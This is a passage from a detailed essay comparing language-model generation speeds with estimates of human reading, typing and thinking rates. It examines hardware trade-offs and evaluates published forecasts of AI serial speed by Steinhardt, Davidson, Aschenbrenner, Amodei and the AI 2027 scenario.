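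Readings from different pages may not be comparable either. In late November, Artificial Analysis' page *GPT-6 Astra* listed speeds of 45 to 49 tokens a second, down from 50 to 67 earlier in the month. OpenAI had by then released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, and may have moved chips to it. The method may also have changed, since one Artificial Analysis chart divides the output by the total request time, including the wait.

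### Fast modes, special chips and text diffusion

Some companies sell the same model at a higher speed for a higher price. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* advertises a fast mode that is up to 2.5 times as fast at twice the price. According to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, Claude Opus 5 has a fast mode that is also roughly 2.5 times as fast, which would raise its speed from 53 tokens a second to about 130. The extra charge used to be larger. In February 2026, the programmer Simon Willison reported prices for Claude Opus 4.6 that made its fast mode six times as expensive as its standard mode for long inputs.

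Vercel's *GPT-6 Astra (Fast)* gives a median speed of 84 tokens a second for OpenAI's fast version of GPT-6 Astra, based on requests that Vercel, a web company, passed on for its customers. That is 1.7 to 1.9 times the late-November speed of the ordinary version, again at twice the price. Running fewer streams on each chip would produce this combination of higher speed and higher cost.

Other companies build chips to ease the memory problem itself. Cerebras makes each processor from an entire silicon wafer and keeps the weights in memory on it. Dean lists the memory bandwidth of its WSE-3 as 21,000 terabytes a second, nearly 6,000 times that of an Nvidia H100. But the WSE-3 holds only 44 gigabytes, about half as much as the H100. Kimi's 500 gigabytes of weights would need 12 wafers, which would cost $24 million to $36 million at Dean's estimate of $2 million to $3 million each.

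Few good independent measurements exist for these chips. Digital Applied (2026), a digital agency that tested 30 combinations of model and service over 90 days, reported 525 tokens a second for the open model Qwen 3 235B on Cerebras. It also reported 480 for Llama 4 on Groq's chips, which also keep weights in on-chip memory. The Groq figure is less certain, because the agency elsewhere calls the model Llama 4 405B, and 405B is the size of the older Llama 3.1. OpenAI has claimed 1,000 tokens a second for its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex-Spark, according to AI Tools Aggregator's *OpenAI Unveils GPT-5.3-Codex-Spark with 1000 Tokens/Second for Real-Time Coding*.

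Text diffusion models reach similar speeds by revising many tokens at once. They start with a rough or blank stretch of text and revise it over several passes, so they do not need a separate pass for each token. Inception claimed 1,009 tokens a second for its Mercury 2 model. That is about 50% more than the roughly 655 that Artificial Analysis measured independently, according to AI := Driven (2026), a site that collects AI news. By November the newer Mercury 2.5 had reached 1,178 in Artificial Analysis' tests.

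A diffusion model's tokens per second are a fair measure of how soon its text arrives, but they can mislead in a comparison with human thought because they overstate how many successive steps of reasoning the model can take in a second. When an ordinary model writes 1,000 tokens, each one can build on all the tokens before it. A diffusion model that produces the same text in 20 passes takes only 20 steps in sequence, though it does a great deal of work in parallel at each step.

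### Trading parallel copies for speed

An operator can use the same chips to run a few fast streams or many slow ones. The developers of vLLM, free software for running models, got 163 tokens a second from the open model Qwen 3.5 397B when it handled one request at a time. When it handled 256 requests at once, it completed 7.33 requests a second. If each request produced 1,000 tokens, that would be 7,330 tokens a second in total, or about 29 for each stream.

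Dean works out both ends of the range for *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid AI progress. His example is a model with 10 trillion weights running on 1,000 chips of a type he expects an AI company to build by 2027. Each chip has 17.8 terabytes of memory and a bandwidth of 720 terabytes a second.

To run as many copies as possible, he puts the whole model on every chip:

- The weights take 5 terabytes at half a byte each. Setting aside 1.8 for other purposes leaves 11 for KV caches.
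- At 25 gigabytes of cache for each copy, one chip can run 440 copies, and 1,000 chips can run 440,000.
- Each step reads 5 terabytes of weights and 11 of caches. Dividing 720 by 16 gives 45 tokens a second.

To run each copy as fast as possible, he spreads the model over ten chips and runs only ten copies on them. Together the ten chips read 7,200 terabytes a second, and each step requires reading 5.3 terabytes, nearly all of it weights, so each copy generates about 1,350 tokens a second. The 1,000 chips form 100 such groups, which run 1,000 copies in total.

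The 25 gigabytes per copy are enough only if the model compresses its cache heavily, which Dean does not state. He gives each copy 20,000 tokens of text, 250 layers and 50,000 numbers for each token in each layer. That makes 250 billion numbers, with a tenth of a byte for each. Such compression is plausible, since Kimi's cache for 20,000 tokens would take only about 0.65 gigabytes, though Kimi is a much smaller model.

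Dean's steps amount to a formula for this model and chip, with bandwidth and data in terabytes:

tokens per second = 720 × chips per group ÷ (5 + 0.025 × copies per group)

It also reproduces his forecast for early 2027, in which 4,000 chips run 300,000 copies at 230 tokens a second. It gives that result when each group of four chips runs 300 copies. The table scales this result to 1,000 chips.

| Chips per group | Copies per group | Copies on 1,000 chips | Tokens per second, each copy | Tokens per second, all copies |
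|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 440 | 440,000 | 45 | 19.8 million |
| 4 | 300 | 75,000 | 230 | 17.3 million |
| 10 | 10 | 1,000 | 1,350 | 1.35 million |

Going from 45 to 230 tokens a second reduces total output by only 13%, because the chips run about a sixth as many copies but each is five times as fast. Going from 230 to 1,350 makes each copy another six times as fast but leaves only one copy for every 75. This second step cuts total output far more because the chips read all 5 terabytes of weights to serve just ten streams.

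Forecasters also use a simpler rule: making each stream k² times as fast reduces total throughput by a factor of k. With k = 2, an operator can replace eight copies with one copy that is four times as fast, and gets half as much text in total. With k = 5, one copy that is 25 times as fast replaces 125 copies.

The rule follows from how chips split a matrix multiplication. Suppose each chip holds a d × d block of weights and applies it to b streams. It has to move about d² weights and 2db intermediate values, and do d²b multiplications. If the operator divides both d and b by k, each chip moves 1/k² as much data and does 1/k³ as many multiplications. When data movement limits the speed, each step becomes k² times as fast. But because the blocks are smaller, the model needs k² times as many chips, and it serves only b/k streams, so each chip produces 1/k as many tokens a second as before.

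Dean's two extremes differ by a factor of 30 in speed, so k is about 5.5. The rule predicts that total output would fall by that factor, but in his calculation it falls by a factor of nearly 15. From 45 to 230 tokens a second, the rule predicts a loss of more than half, while his calculation shows a smaller loss. He chose the group sizes separately from the number of streams, whereas the rule changes both together. A forecaster who uses the rule to convert a known number of copies into a very high speed could therefore overestimate the output several times over.

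Both methods also leave out the fixed delay at each step. At 1,350 tokens a second, a step lasts 0.74 milliseconds. Adding the 5 milliseconds that Epoch AI found on Nvidia's systems would cut the speed to about 174 tokens a second. The same delay would slow a stream of 45 tokens a second only to 37. The chips of 2027 would need much shorter delays as well as more bandwidth to get close to 1,350 tokens a second with one pass per token.

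## The ratios forecasters have proposed

Forecasters have put the speed of AI at between half and 125 times human speed. The human rates they use range from 75 to 600 words a minute, and one of the best-known ratios is given without a human rate. Comparing the proposals requires converting each one back into tokens per second.

### Steinhardt's forecast for 2030

*What will GPT-2030 look like?* (Steinhardt, June 2023) tried to predict the large language models of 2030. Steinhardt took the speed of human thought to be 380 words a minute, or about 500 tokens. His colleague Lev McKinney timed GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 by having them count up from 1 and stopping them after a set number of tokens. He varied that number to separate the time per token from the fixed delay at the start. By this measure, GPT-4 ran at almost exactly human speed and GPT-3.5 at about three times human speed.

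For 2030, Steinhardt gave a median of five times human speed, or 42 tokens a second. His range of 0.5 to 20 times, or about 4 to 167 tokens a second, covers only the middle half of his probabilities, and he thought even that was probably too narrow. Larger models run more slowly, especially if they have more layers. Among the open models he tested, one ten times the size of another was about a quarter as fast. Better chips and software increase speed, and companies have a commercial reason to make models at least as fast as people can read. After more than ten hours on data about model sizes and chips, he still could not tell which effect would be larger. He settled on five because he expected further speed to bring little practical benefit.

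He also suspected that 1.33 tokens per word was too low and that 1.5 or 2 would be more realistic. At two tokens per word, a person thinks at 760 tokens a minute. GPT-4 would then run at about 0.65 times human speed instead of matching it, and a model would need to generate 63 tokens a second to reach his median.

The 125 figure comes from the k² rule for trading throughput for speed. With k = 5, a model that starts at 5 times human speed becomes k² = 25 times faster, reaching 125 times human speed, or about 1,040 tokens a second. At that rate, it would do eight hours of human thinking in under four minutes.

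Steinhardt supported such large speed-ups with the example of GPT-3, whose main multiplication uses a grid of 12,288 by 49,152 weights. An A100 chip can work on a block as small as 1,024 by 1,024 before memory limits its speed, so the grid divides into 12 × 48 = 576 blocks, one per chip. A standard machine has eight chips, so this is 72 times as many. Allowing for overhead, he estimated that the model would run about 30 times as fast.

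Newer chips do not necessarily leave more room for this. When an operator splits the work as finely as possible, the speed is proportional to M³ ÷ C², where M is a chip's memory bandwidth and C is its rate of arithmetic. By his figures, this value fell from 87 million on the A100 to 7.2 million on the H100, because the rate of arithmetic rose much more than memory bandwidth. But he lists the H100 at 2,000 trillion operations a second, twice the rate that Dean gives for 16-bit arithmetic. Using Dean's rate quadruples the H100's value to 29 million, which makes the drop threefold instead of twelvefold.

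Steinhardt also makes a mistake when he applies the rule to many copies. He starts with 1.8 million copies at 5 times human speed, each of which does a year of work in 2.4 months. He then says that an operator could run a fifth as many, or 360,000, at 125 times human speed, and that each would do a year of work in three days. But a fifth as many copies at 25 times the original speed would produce five times as much in total, and under the rule, output should fall to a fifth. Each fast copy has to replace 125 slow ones, which leaves 14,400. They could still do 360,000 years of work, but it would take them 2.4 months.

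### Davidson, Aschenbrenner and Gilmore

Tom Davidson, a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, counted one person as 10 tokens a second, or 450 words a minute, when he estimated how many copies of GPT-4 OpenAI could run. In an interview he instead used 10 words a second, or 600 words a minute. Even the lower rate is nearly twice the speed of silent reading. Davidson meant the figure to be generous, enough to cover everything a person writes, says and thinks. A higher human rate makes each copy of the model equivalent to fewer people, which lowers the estimate of AI labour.

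Davidson's benchmark for human speed is 10 tokens a second, and GPT-4 was slightly slower than that in April 2023. His June 2023 report on how fast AI might take off lists a tenfold advantage in serial speed for future systems, which would require 100 tokens a second by the same benchmark.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, gave a much lower figure in *Situational Awareness*, his June 2024 essay on the future of AI. He put a person's internal monologue at 100 tokens, or 75 words, a minute, which is half the pace of ordinary speech. He did not say that people always talk to themselves this slowly, and the rate is easier to defend as an average over a working day. If someone's inner voice runs at 150 words a minute and is active half the time, the average is 75.

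The same rate fits another part of the essay, where Aschenbrenner matches amounts of model output to the time he would spend on a problem:

- Thousands of tokens correspond to half an hour. At 100 a minute, half an hour is 3,000.
- Tens of thousands correspond to half a workday. Four hours is 24,000.
- Hundreds of thousands correspond to a workweek. Forty hours is 240,000.
- Millions correspond to several months. One million tokens takes about four 40-hour weeks, so several months would be a few million.

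At Aschenbrenner's rate of 100 tokens a minute, a human worker takes a week to get through the 240,000 tokens that Epoch AI allots to a day. He expected AI systems to run at ten or more times human speed soon after they matched people in ability. Ten times his human rate is only 17 tokens a second, and GPT-4 already ran at about half that in April 2023. That made it five times as fast as a person by his rate, whereas Steinhardt had measured the same model at human speed.

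David Gilmore's unit, the "thought-hour", falls between the two. It is 10,000 tokens, or 2.8 tokens a second over an hour. Gilmore appears to start from 12,000 words an hour (200 a minute) and count each word as one token. At 1.33 tokens per word, 12,000 words would be 16,000 tokens. A model that writes 100 tokens a second produces 36 thought-hours every hour if a thought-hour is 10,000 tokens, but only 22.5 if it is 16,000.

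### Amodei's page of text

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, proposed the widest range. In *Machines of Loving Grace*, an essay from October 2024, he expected powerful AI to absorb information and generate actions at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. He said existing systems already worked at about that speed, reading a page in a couple of seconds and writing one in perhaps 20. Larger models tended to run more slowly, but he said better chips had roughly offset this so far.

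He gave no human rates, but the ratios can be estimated for a page of 500 words. Someone who reads 238 words a minute needs 126 seconds to read it, so a system that reads it in two seconds is 63 times as fast. Someone who types 52 words a minute needs 577 seconds to type it, so a system that writes it in 20 seconds is 29 times as fast. Both ratios are inside Amodei's range, as are the ratios for a page of 250 words, which are 32 and 14.

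The typist in this test only copies. If a person takes an hour to compose the page, the system is 180 times as fast, which is above the range. Programming gives similar results. At ten tokens a line, a model that writes 50 tokens a second produces 18,000 lines of code an hour, and few programmers write even 180. This comparison doesn't account for the quality of the code.

Amodei compares models' reading speed with people's reading speed, and writing speed with writing speed, which is fairer than dividing a model's writing speed by a person's reading speed. But his figures don't show that the systems of 2024 thought 10 times as fast as people. A 500-word page in 20 seconds is 25 words a second, or about 33 tokens a second. That is 6.3 times a person's reading speed and 3.9 times a rate of 380 words a minute.

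The top of his range for reading is far too low for long texts. Reading a page in two seconds works out to about 330 tokens a second, but much of that time is probably the fixed delay before any answer. Command A+ processes long inputs at 22,000 tokens a second or more, over 4,000 times as fast as a person reads.

### AI 2027

The human rate in *AI 2027* is the same as Davidson's higher one. In the scenario's compute forecast, from April 2025, Dean equates 500 words a second with 50 times human thinking speed, which implies that people think at 10 words a second. That is 600 words a minute, more than one and a half times Steinhardt's 380.

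The forecast's summary projects that in late 2027 the leading AI company will run about 1 million AI copies at 50 times human speed. Its detailed table instead gives 600,000 copies at 430 tokens a second, or about 32 times human speed. The rows below convert both speeds at three-quarters of a word per token.

| Period | Copies | Tokens per second, each copy | Words per second | Ratio at 10 words a second |
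|---|---|---|---|---|
| First quarter of 2027 | 300,000 | 230 | 173 | 17 |
| Second quarter | 400,000 | 290 | 218 | 22 |
| Third quarter | 500,000 | 360 | 270 | 27 |
| Fourth quarter | 600,000 | 430 | 323 | 32 |
| Summary, end of 2027 | 1,000,000 | 667 | 500 | 50 |

Dean also gives an average of about 300,000 copies at around 20 times human speed through 2027. That fits the first quarter but is low for the whole year, since the four quarters average 450,000 copies at about 25 times human speed.

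Confusing words with tokens would not explain the gap. Counting 430 tokens as 430 words would give a ratio of 43 for the fourth quarter, still short of 50, and the number of copies would still be wrong. Assuming a human rate of 380 words a minute would come closer, because 430 tokens a second is 51 times that rate. But the summary gives the speed as 500 words a second, or 667 tokens, and that figure doesn't depend on the human rate.

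The chips might be able to deliver the higher figures. By the end of 2027, Dean's company has the equivalent of 10,000 chips specialised for this work, which together read 7.2 million terabytes a second. The table's 600,000 copies produce 258 million tokens a second, so the chips can read 28 gigabytes per token. The summary's copies produce 667 million tokens a second, which leaves 11 gigabytes per token. In Dean's worked example for early 2027, reading each copy's cache alone takes 25 gigabytes per token. The late 2027 model is a fifth of the size and could have a much smaller cache, but Dean does not say how small. The summary's total output is 2.6 times the table's, so a forecaster who quotes "1 million copies at 50x" is using the more optimistic version.

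More recent estimates rely less on a speed ratio. Epoch AI corrects its ratio for the number of tokens used per task, and Li and Bye compare only working hours. 01.me counts 100 tokens a second as one employee, which amounts to a ratio of 1. The same speed is 12 times Steinhardt's estimate of the human rate.

### One machine speed against every human rate

Much of the disagreement remains even when the machine speed is the same. The table below compares the human rates above with two machine speeds. One is 100 tokens a second, for a fast leading model in late 2026. The other is 493 tokens a minute, or 8.2 a second, for GPT-4 in April 2023.

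| Human reference rate | Words per minute | Tokens per second | Ratio for a model at 100 tokens a second | Ratio for GPT-4 in April 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typing | 52 | 1.2 | 87 | 7.1 |
| Inner monologue (Aschenbrenner) | 75 | 1.7 | 60 | 4.9 |
| Thought-hour (Gilmore) | 125 | 2.8 | 36 | 3.0 |
| Listening to ordinary speech | 150 | 3.3 | 30 | 2.5 |
| Silent reading | 238 | 5.3 | 19 | 1.6 |
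| Inner speech in fragments (Steinhardt) | 380 | 8.4 | 12 | 0.97 |
| Ten tokens a second (Davidson) | 450 | 10 | 10 | 0.82 |
| Ten words a second (Davidson, Dean) | 600 | 13.3 | 7.5 | 0.62 |

The highest ratio in each column is nearly 12 times the lowest, which is about as large as the difference between the two machines. Choosing another human rate can therefore change the result as much as three and a half years of progress in serial speed. Whether GPT-4 was faster or slower than a person in 2023 depended on the rate chosen.

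Aschenbrenner's and Davidson's rates are round numbers meant to cover all of a person's thinking while working, and they differ by a factor of six to eight. The only rate for thinking that comes from an experiment is 380 words a minute. Forecasters who disagree about whether AI thinks 8 or 60 times as fast as people may be assuming the same AI speed but different rates of human thought.

### The forecasts and the speeds of late 2026

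One can check each forecast by comparing the speed it requires with the speed the leading models reached, using the same human rate for both. In Amodei's row, that rate is typing speed. In early November 2026, the leading models mostly wrote 50 to 100 tokens a second.

| Forecast | Forecast ratio | Tokens per second required | Leading models, late 2026, on the same human rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steinhardt, for 2030 | 5 | 42 | 6 to 12 |
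| Steinhardt, with throughput given up | 125 | 1,040 | 6 to 12 |
| Davidson, future systems | 10 | 100 | 5 to 10 |
| Aschenbrenner, soon after human-level AI | 10 or more | 17 or more | 30 to 60 |
| Amodei, writing | 10 to 100 | 12 to 116 | 43 to 87 |
| Dean, first quarter of 2027 | 17 | 230 | 4 to 7.5 |
| Dean, summary for end of 2027 | 50 | 667 | 4 to 7.5 |

Steinhardt's median was too low, or at least models reached it earlier than he forecast. A version of GPT-4 passed it in November 2023, five months after he published, though it later slowed to 2.4 times human speed on his measure. By late 2026, more than three years before 2030, the leading models were above the median again, though still well within his range. The comparison slightly favors the models, because his forecast assumes that operators get as much total output as possible from their chips, while a commercial service that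 runs fewer streams to please its users gives up some throughput for speed.

No leading model is close to 125 times human speed. Mercury 2.5 and Celeris-1 are fast enough, but neither has an overall ability score from Artificial Analysis. Companies' fast modes are a small step in the direction Steinhardt described. His rule implies that a stream 2.5 times as fast costs about 1.6 times as much per token, but Anthropic charges twice as much. OpenAI also charges double for a stream 1.7 to 1.9 times as fast, which the rule implies would cost 1.3 to 1.4 times as much. Prices include profit, so the difference doesn't refute the rule, but customers pay more for speed than the rule alone would suggest.

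Whether Amodei's figure of 20 seconds per page holds now depends on how much a model reasons before it writes. At its lowest reasoning setting, GPT-6 Astra would write 500 words in about 16 seconds, 36 times as fast as the typist. At its highest, it would take about six minutes, 1.6 times as fast. Claude Opus 5.5 at its highest setting would take ten and a half minutes, longer than the typist. Amodei published just as reasoning models were arriving, and his observation that larger models and better chips roughly cancel out does not account for models that write thousands of hidden tokens before starting the page.

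*AI 2027* forecasts the largest increase in speed. Its figure for early 2027 requires an AI company's internal models to average 230 tokens a second. In November 2026, no public model with an index of 50 or more ran faster than 139 tokens a second. The gap may be wider than these figures suggest, because Dean counts passes through the model, while public speeds can include several tokens per pass from speculative decoding. But his forecast is for specialised chips inside one company, and their speed can't be judged from public services.

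## Arguments for a higher or a lower ratio

A model that writes 100 tokens a second is 87 times as fast as a typist but only 12 times as fast as a person thinking at 380 words a minute. Some people think typing is the fairer comparison, while others think even 12 is too high. The AI researcher Ege Erdil argued in *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think* that the models of January 2024 did not think faster than people in any meaningful sense.

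### Comparing writing with writing and thinking with thinking

The argument for a high ratio is that it should compare how fast people and models produce text. People do this by typing or speaking and models by decoding, which gives a ratio of 87 for typing or 30 for speaking. Steinhardt gave one reason to favour this view in *What will GPT-2030 look like?* Models write while they think, and some of what they write, such as code or arguments with references, takes people much longer to write than ordinary prose.

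Those who favour a low ratio point out that reasoning models write mostly working notes, which few people read and whose closest human equivalent is inner speech. Steinhardt also gave wordiness as a reason for an even lower ratio, since each word a model writes conveys less than a person's. He thought developers could train models to be terser, but he wasn't sure that models could become as concise as the fragments people think in.

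Most jobs involve both thinking and writing. Suppose a person thinks about a memo for 30 minutes at 380 words a minute and then types its 600 words in 11.5 minutes. A model at 100 tokens a second writes the memo in 8 seconds, which is 87 times as fast. If it thinks for as many tokens as the person did, about 15,200, that takes another 152 seconds, which is 12 times as fast. Over the whole job, the model is 16 times as fast, close to the ratio for thinking alone, because thinking takes up most of the time for both. If the model needs ten times as many tokens to think, it is only 1.6 times as fast over the whole job.

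The typing ratio suits jobs that need little thought, such as retyping a document in a new format. For harder jobs, it overstates the model's speed advantage.

### Whether wordless thought makes people faster

People can think without words, as when someone sees that a sofa will not fit through a door. Hurlburt's students often had thoughts like this, and leaving them out makes the human rate too low and the speed ratio too high.

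The size of the correction depends on how much a minute of wordless thought accomplishes. The students' inner speech alone came to about 25,000 tokens in an eight-hour day, and a model running for the same eight hours at 100 tokens a second produces 115 times as many. If a wordless minute accomplishes as much as a minute of inner speech, the person's full day should be counted at 150 words a minute, which gives 96,000 tokens and lowers the ratio to 30. Epoch AI's daily total already includes this allowance.

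Wordless thought would have to be worth far more than that for the person to match the model. Even starting from 380 words a minute, wordless thought would have to multiply the person's effective rate by 12. Korba's higher figure of 4,000 words a minute would nearly be enough, but it is based on the words people needed to explain their thinking afterwards.

Models also do most of their computation without producing words. Erdil estimates that a leading model of early 2024 did between 100 billion and a trillion operations per token, spread over about 100 layers. Only the final result became text. Counting people's unspoken thinking but not this computation would make the comparison lopsided.

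Measuring information instead of words does not show that wordless thought is fast either. Zheng and Meister considered the game Twenty Questions, in which one player thinks of an object and another tries to identify it with yes-or-no questions. Twenty questions can distinguish about a million objects, so choosing one conveys 20 bits. Choosing takes a few seconds, which gives 10 bits a second or less, even though the player doesn't have to put the choice into words. *Can't This Thing Go Any Faster* (Isaacs-Thomas, 2025) points out that the senses deliver information far faster. But the calculation for Twenty Questions counts only the final choice, so if a player considered and rejected five animals before settling on a giraffe, it leaves out the thought given to those five.

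Wordless thought gives good reason to doubt any exact figure for the speed of human thinking, but it is only weak evidence that people are as fast as models. Timing a person and a model on the same task avoids the problem, because the person's time includes every kind of thought.

### Quality against speed

Larger models are usually better, but they usually write more slowly. In Steinhardt's tests of open models, making a model k times as large divided its speed by about k^0.6. The same relation held on very different hardware a year later. Willison (2024) reported in *Cerebras Inference* that Cerebras ran a Llama model with 8 billion weights at 1,800 tokens a second and one with 70 billion at 450. The larger model has 8.75 times as many weights, so by this relation it should be 3.7 times slower, and it was 4 times slower.

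Erdil concluded that time per token is a poor measure of thinking speed. A program can produce random tokens almost instantly, and better tokens take longer to produce. GPT-4 was slower per token than GPT-3.5, but he considered it faster at thinking on any difficult task.

Since then, developers have weakened the link between size and speed by building models that use only part of their weights for each token. DeepSeek V3.1 has 671 billion weights and uses 37 billion for each token. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B works the same way. According to SiliconANGLE's *Cerebras delivers blazing speed for OpenAI’s new open-model* (2025), Cerebras claimed about 3,000 tokens a second for the OpenAI model, nearly seven times the speed of the 70-billion-weight Llama a year earlier.

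Erdil was right that better answers take longer, but much of the extra time now comes from generating more tokens. At its highest reasoning setting, GPT-6 Astra scores 14 points higher on Artificial Analysis' index than at its lowest, but its answers take 28 times as long. The speed ratio does not reflect this difference because the tokens come out just as quickly at both settings.

Speed can also make up for lower quality, because an operator can run a small, fast model several times and keep the best answer. The essayist Gwern, in *LLMs Can Be Faster Than You Think*, suggests that a model given ten attempts might match one about ten times as large. This works only if someone can tell which answer is best. A programmer can run tests on ten versions of a function, but a manager with ten business strategies may have no quick way to find the best one.

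### The argument from brain computation

Erdil's claim that models did not think faster than people rests on a comparison of computing power:

- The human brain does the equivalent of about 10^15 operations a second, roughly as many as an Nvidia H100.
- A leading model of early 2024 needed 10^11 to 10^12 operations for each token.
- Dividing the first figure by the second gives 1,000 to 10,000 tokens a second.

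A brain with that much computing power could therefore run the model 20 to 200 times as fast as a single stream on a GPU, which Erdil estimated at 50 tokens a second. On this view, people handle few words per second because they put so much computation into each one. A person reading 5.3 tokens a second would have about 190 trillion operations available for each token, at least 190 times as many as the model used. The brain also uses only 20 watts, while an H100 uses 700.

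One commenter objected that a chip's operation count is the amount of arithmetic a user can get out of it, while the brain's is a guess about what happens inside. Even if simulating the brain neuron by neuron required 10^15 operations a second, another method might reach the same conclusions with far fewer. Erdil replied that the computing power a neural network uses is closely linked to its abilities. He also thought that the computing power needed to run GPT-4 mattered even if someone later found a way to get the same results with less, and that the same was true of the brain.

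Operations per second may also be the wrong unit. Moving data usually limits a model's decoding speed, so a comparison based on communication might be more relevant. AI Impacts' *Brain performance in TEPS* proposes counting the connections between neurons that carry a signal each second, which corresponds to a computer benchmark called traversed edges per second (TEPS). But it notes that a computer can use its connections to represent many different networks, and nobody knows how to use a brain so flexibly.

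A further weakness is that 1,000 to 10,000 tokens a second is a throughput, which can be the total of many streams running in parallel. Erdil's own estimate for chips assumed that each token takes 200 multiplications in sequence. An engineer in the discussion put the brain's working rate at about 1,000 steps a second. If neurons could do each multiplication in one such step, one stream would run at 5 tokens a second, and the brain would have to work on 200 streams at once to reach 1,000. The calculation suggests that the brain has a great deal of capacity, but not that it can complete a long chain of dependent steps quickly.

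Erdil chose throughput because he thinks total computation is a better indicator of what AI can do than the speed of one stream. Eight billion people, each performing 10^15 operations per second, would together perform 8 × 10^24. By his figures, matching that would take about eight billion H100s. If AI systems together did far more arithmetic than humanity, he would accept that their thinking had become faster in an important sense.

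### How soon the problem gets solved

Another commenter replied that people care only about how fast a system solves problems, not how many operations it performs. He wrote that whenever people had got AI to do a task at all, from arithmetic to text and images, it had done the task far faster than a human.

Erdil answered that "far faster" covered very different gaps. A fast typist writes perhaps one word a second, and he estimated that a model writes about 20, making it about 20 times faster. For multiplying 32-bit numbers, the factor is ten billion or more. The advantage shrinks greatly as the task gets harder, which is a reason to doubt that it is general. The comparison of writing speeds also needs to account for the quality of the text.

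Erdil offered chess as a counterexample. In 1997, IBM's Deep Blue was about as strong as the world champion, Garry Kasparov, but it needed a supercomputer. Programs on home computers were weaker at normal time limits. Erdil argued that they would have played better than Deep Blue if given vastly more time per move, so they had the necessary ability but were slower than a person. A commenter doubted this, because a home computer with 16 megabytes of memory might not have been able to use the extra time. He added that human players also gain from extra time, since they search the important lines more deeply. Erdil replied that this missed the point, because a slow machine would be expected to lose to a person when both have the same amount of time.

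Erdil also thought that people count AI as able to do a task only once it can do it fast. Nobody announced that AI could play Go when programs were at amateur level, although a program with enough time and memory could in principle have played extremely well. If a task counts as solved only once a machine beats the best people at normal speed, machines will by definition be faster at every solved task. He accepted a weaker version of the claim, that AI goes quickly from being much slower than people to being much faster, because the computation it needs falls steeply.

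A third participant proposed comparing times only on tasks that both people and AI can do, and mainly on the hardest of those. He estimated that, by this test, the language models of 2024 were 10 to 100 times as fast as people. Erdil objected that a calculator would then count as thinking faster than GPT-4. He preferred to say that a system is faster at a certain range of tasks, because people use the general claim that AI thinks faster to predict that it will speed up the course of history. The third participant agreed that this prediction holds only for AI that can do the relevant work, such as independent research. If language models could do that work, he expected them to do it 10 to 100 times as fast as people.

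The commenters' definition of speed is better, since people who need a job done care when it will be ready. But it does not guarantee a high ratio. On programming tasks that take a person an hour, GPT-5's token use implies that it would take between about a quarter of the programmer's time and nearly three times as long, well short of 10 to 100 times as fast. Erdil argued that the models of the time lost their speed advantage once quality counted too. He did not deny that AI can think faster than people.

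### Whether speeds are drifting towards human speed

Matthew Barnett, a forecaster, expected the demand for quality to keep AI from becoming extremely fast. He pointed out that GPT-4 was slower than GPT-3.5 but that he and many others mostly preferred it, and he saw a broad trend towards something like human speed. He expected customers to accept delays in exchange for better decisions as models take on larger problems. He guessed that AI handling the most complex economic decisions would be within a factor of 10 to 100 of human speed, and that it might even be slower than a person for some very important tasks.

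His opponent in the discussion thought this could not last through explosive growth. An economy that doubles within weeks has to design and build physical things extremely quickly, which requires very fast thinking. He also predicted that, in the shorter term, customers in many applications would strongly prefer models that generate tokens much faster than people do. Barnett agreed about some applications but not about work such as running a company. He added that physical limits could favour either side, depending on whether they allow very useful large models or very useful fast ones.

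In 2023, the leading models generated text about as fast as a person thinks, if thought runs at 380 words a minute. By late 2026, they were 6 to 12 times as fast as that. Cerebras, which uses specialised hardware, advertises up to 750 tokens a second for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model from earlier in 2026. That would be 89 times the thinking rate, compared with the 125 times that Steinhardt thought possible, but it is a maximum quoted by the company selling the service.

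Barnett was therefore wrong about the trend in tokens per second, but his guess of a factor of 10 to 100 covers even the Cerebras figure. His prediction about what customers would tolerate has also held up fairly well. Besides GPT-6 Astra's quickest setting, OpenAI sells one where people wait almost six minutes for a better answer.

### How much room the hardware leaves

Gwern argues that current speeds are nowhere near a limit. His example is a Llama model with 70 billion weights that ran at 1,500 tokens a second on Cerebras hardware and finished a programming task in 1.5 seconds. He lists ten ways to cut this time and would not be surprised if together they reduced it to about 10 milliseconds, which would be 150 times faster.

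Some of his proposals make each step quicker. Engineers could run the chips at higher clock speeds with better cooling, merge several layers of the model into one, or make a chip with the model's weights built permanently into its circuits. Other proposals reduce the number of steps. With a much larger vocabulary and a programming language designed for AI that had a huge library of ready-made functions, the model could write a whole program in a handful of tokens. Developers could also train it to reason in fewer words or to reason internally.

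A speed ratio would barely reflect the time saved by shortening the text. The task in his example took 1.5 seconds at 1,500 tokens a second, so it used at most 2,250 tokens. Producing all of them in 10 milliseconds would take 225,000 tokens a second. If the program fitted into 30 tokens, 3,000 tokens a second would be enough, and Cerebras already claims that speed for gpt-oss-120B. The task would finish 150 times sooner, but the model would generate tokens only twice as fast.

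Progress so far supports the first part of Gwern's case. The same company ran a 70-billion-weight Llama at 450 tokens a second in August 2024, and had more than tripled that speed by the time of his example. Newer conventional systems have also improved most at high speeds. *Cerebras* (Xie, Nanos and Kan, 2026), a report from the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, compares Nvidia's 72-chip GB300 system with the older H100. The newer system has 20 times the throughput at 40 tokens a second for each user, and 100 times at 120 tokens a second. This eases Steinhardt's worry that newer chips would leave less room for fast streams, though the GB300 also benefits from better links between its chips.

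However, nobody has come close to the 10-millisecond program. On the Nvidia systems that Epoch AI studied, a fixed delay of 5 milliseconds would leave time for only two passes through the model. Cerebras' on-chip memory allows much faster steps but reduces total throughput, as Xie and colleagues note.

A commenter under Erdil's essay reached a similar view of the hardware by comparing power density. A desktop processor gives off about 1,000 watts per cubic centimetre and a brain about 0.01. If engineers learned to run the brain's computation on chips, which nobody knows how to do, they could use up to 100,000 times as much power in the same space and run the computation far faster.

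Gwern doubts that anyone will need complicated programs in milliseconds. He is more interested in contests, where being slightly faster can matter more than being smarter. A robot hand with a high-speed camera needs almost no intelligence to win every game of rock-paper-scissors, because it can see the opponent's move and counter it in time. A trader whose orders arrive a nanosecond earlier can take most of the profitable trades. Even a very high speed ratio has practical value in such contests, but they are little evidence of its value for work like drafting a contract, where milliseconds don't matter.

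### Whether speed beyond five times human is worth having

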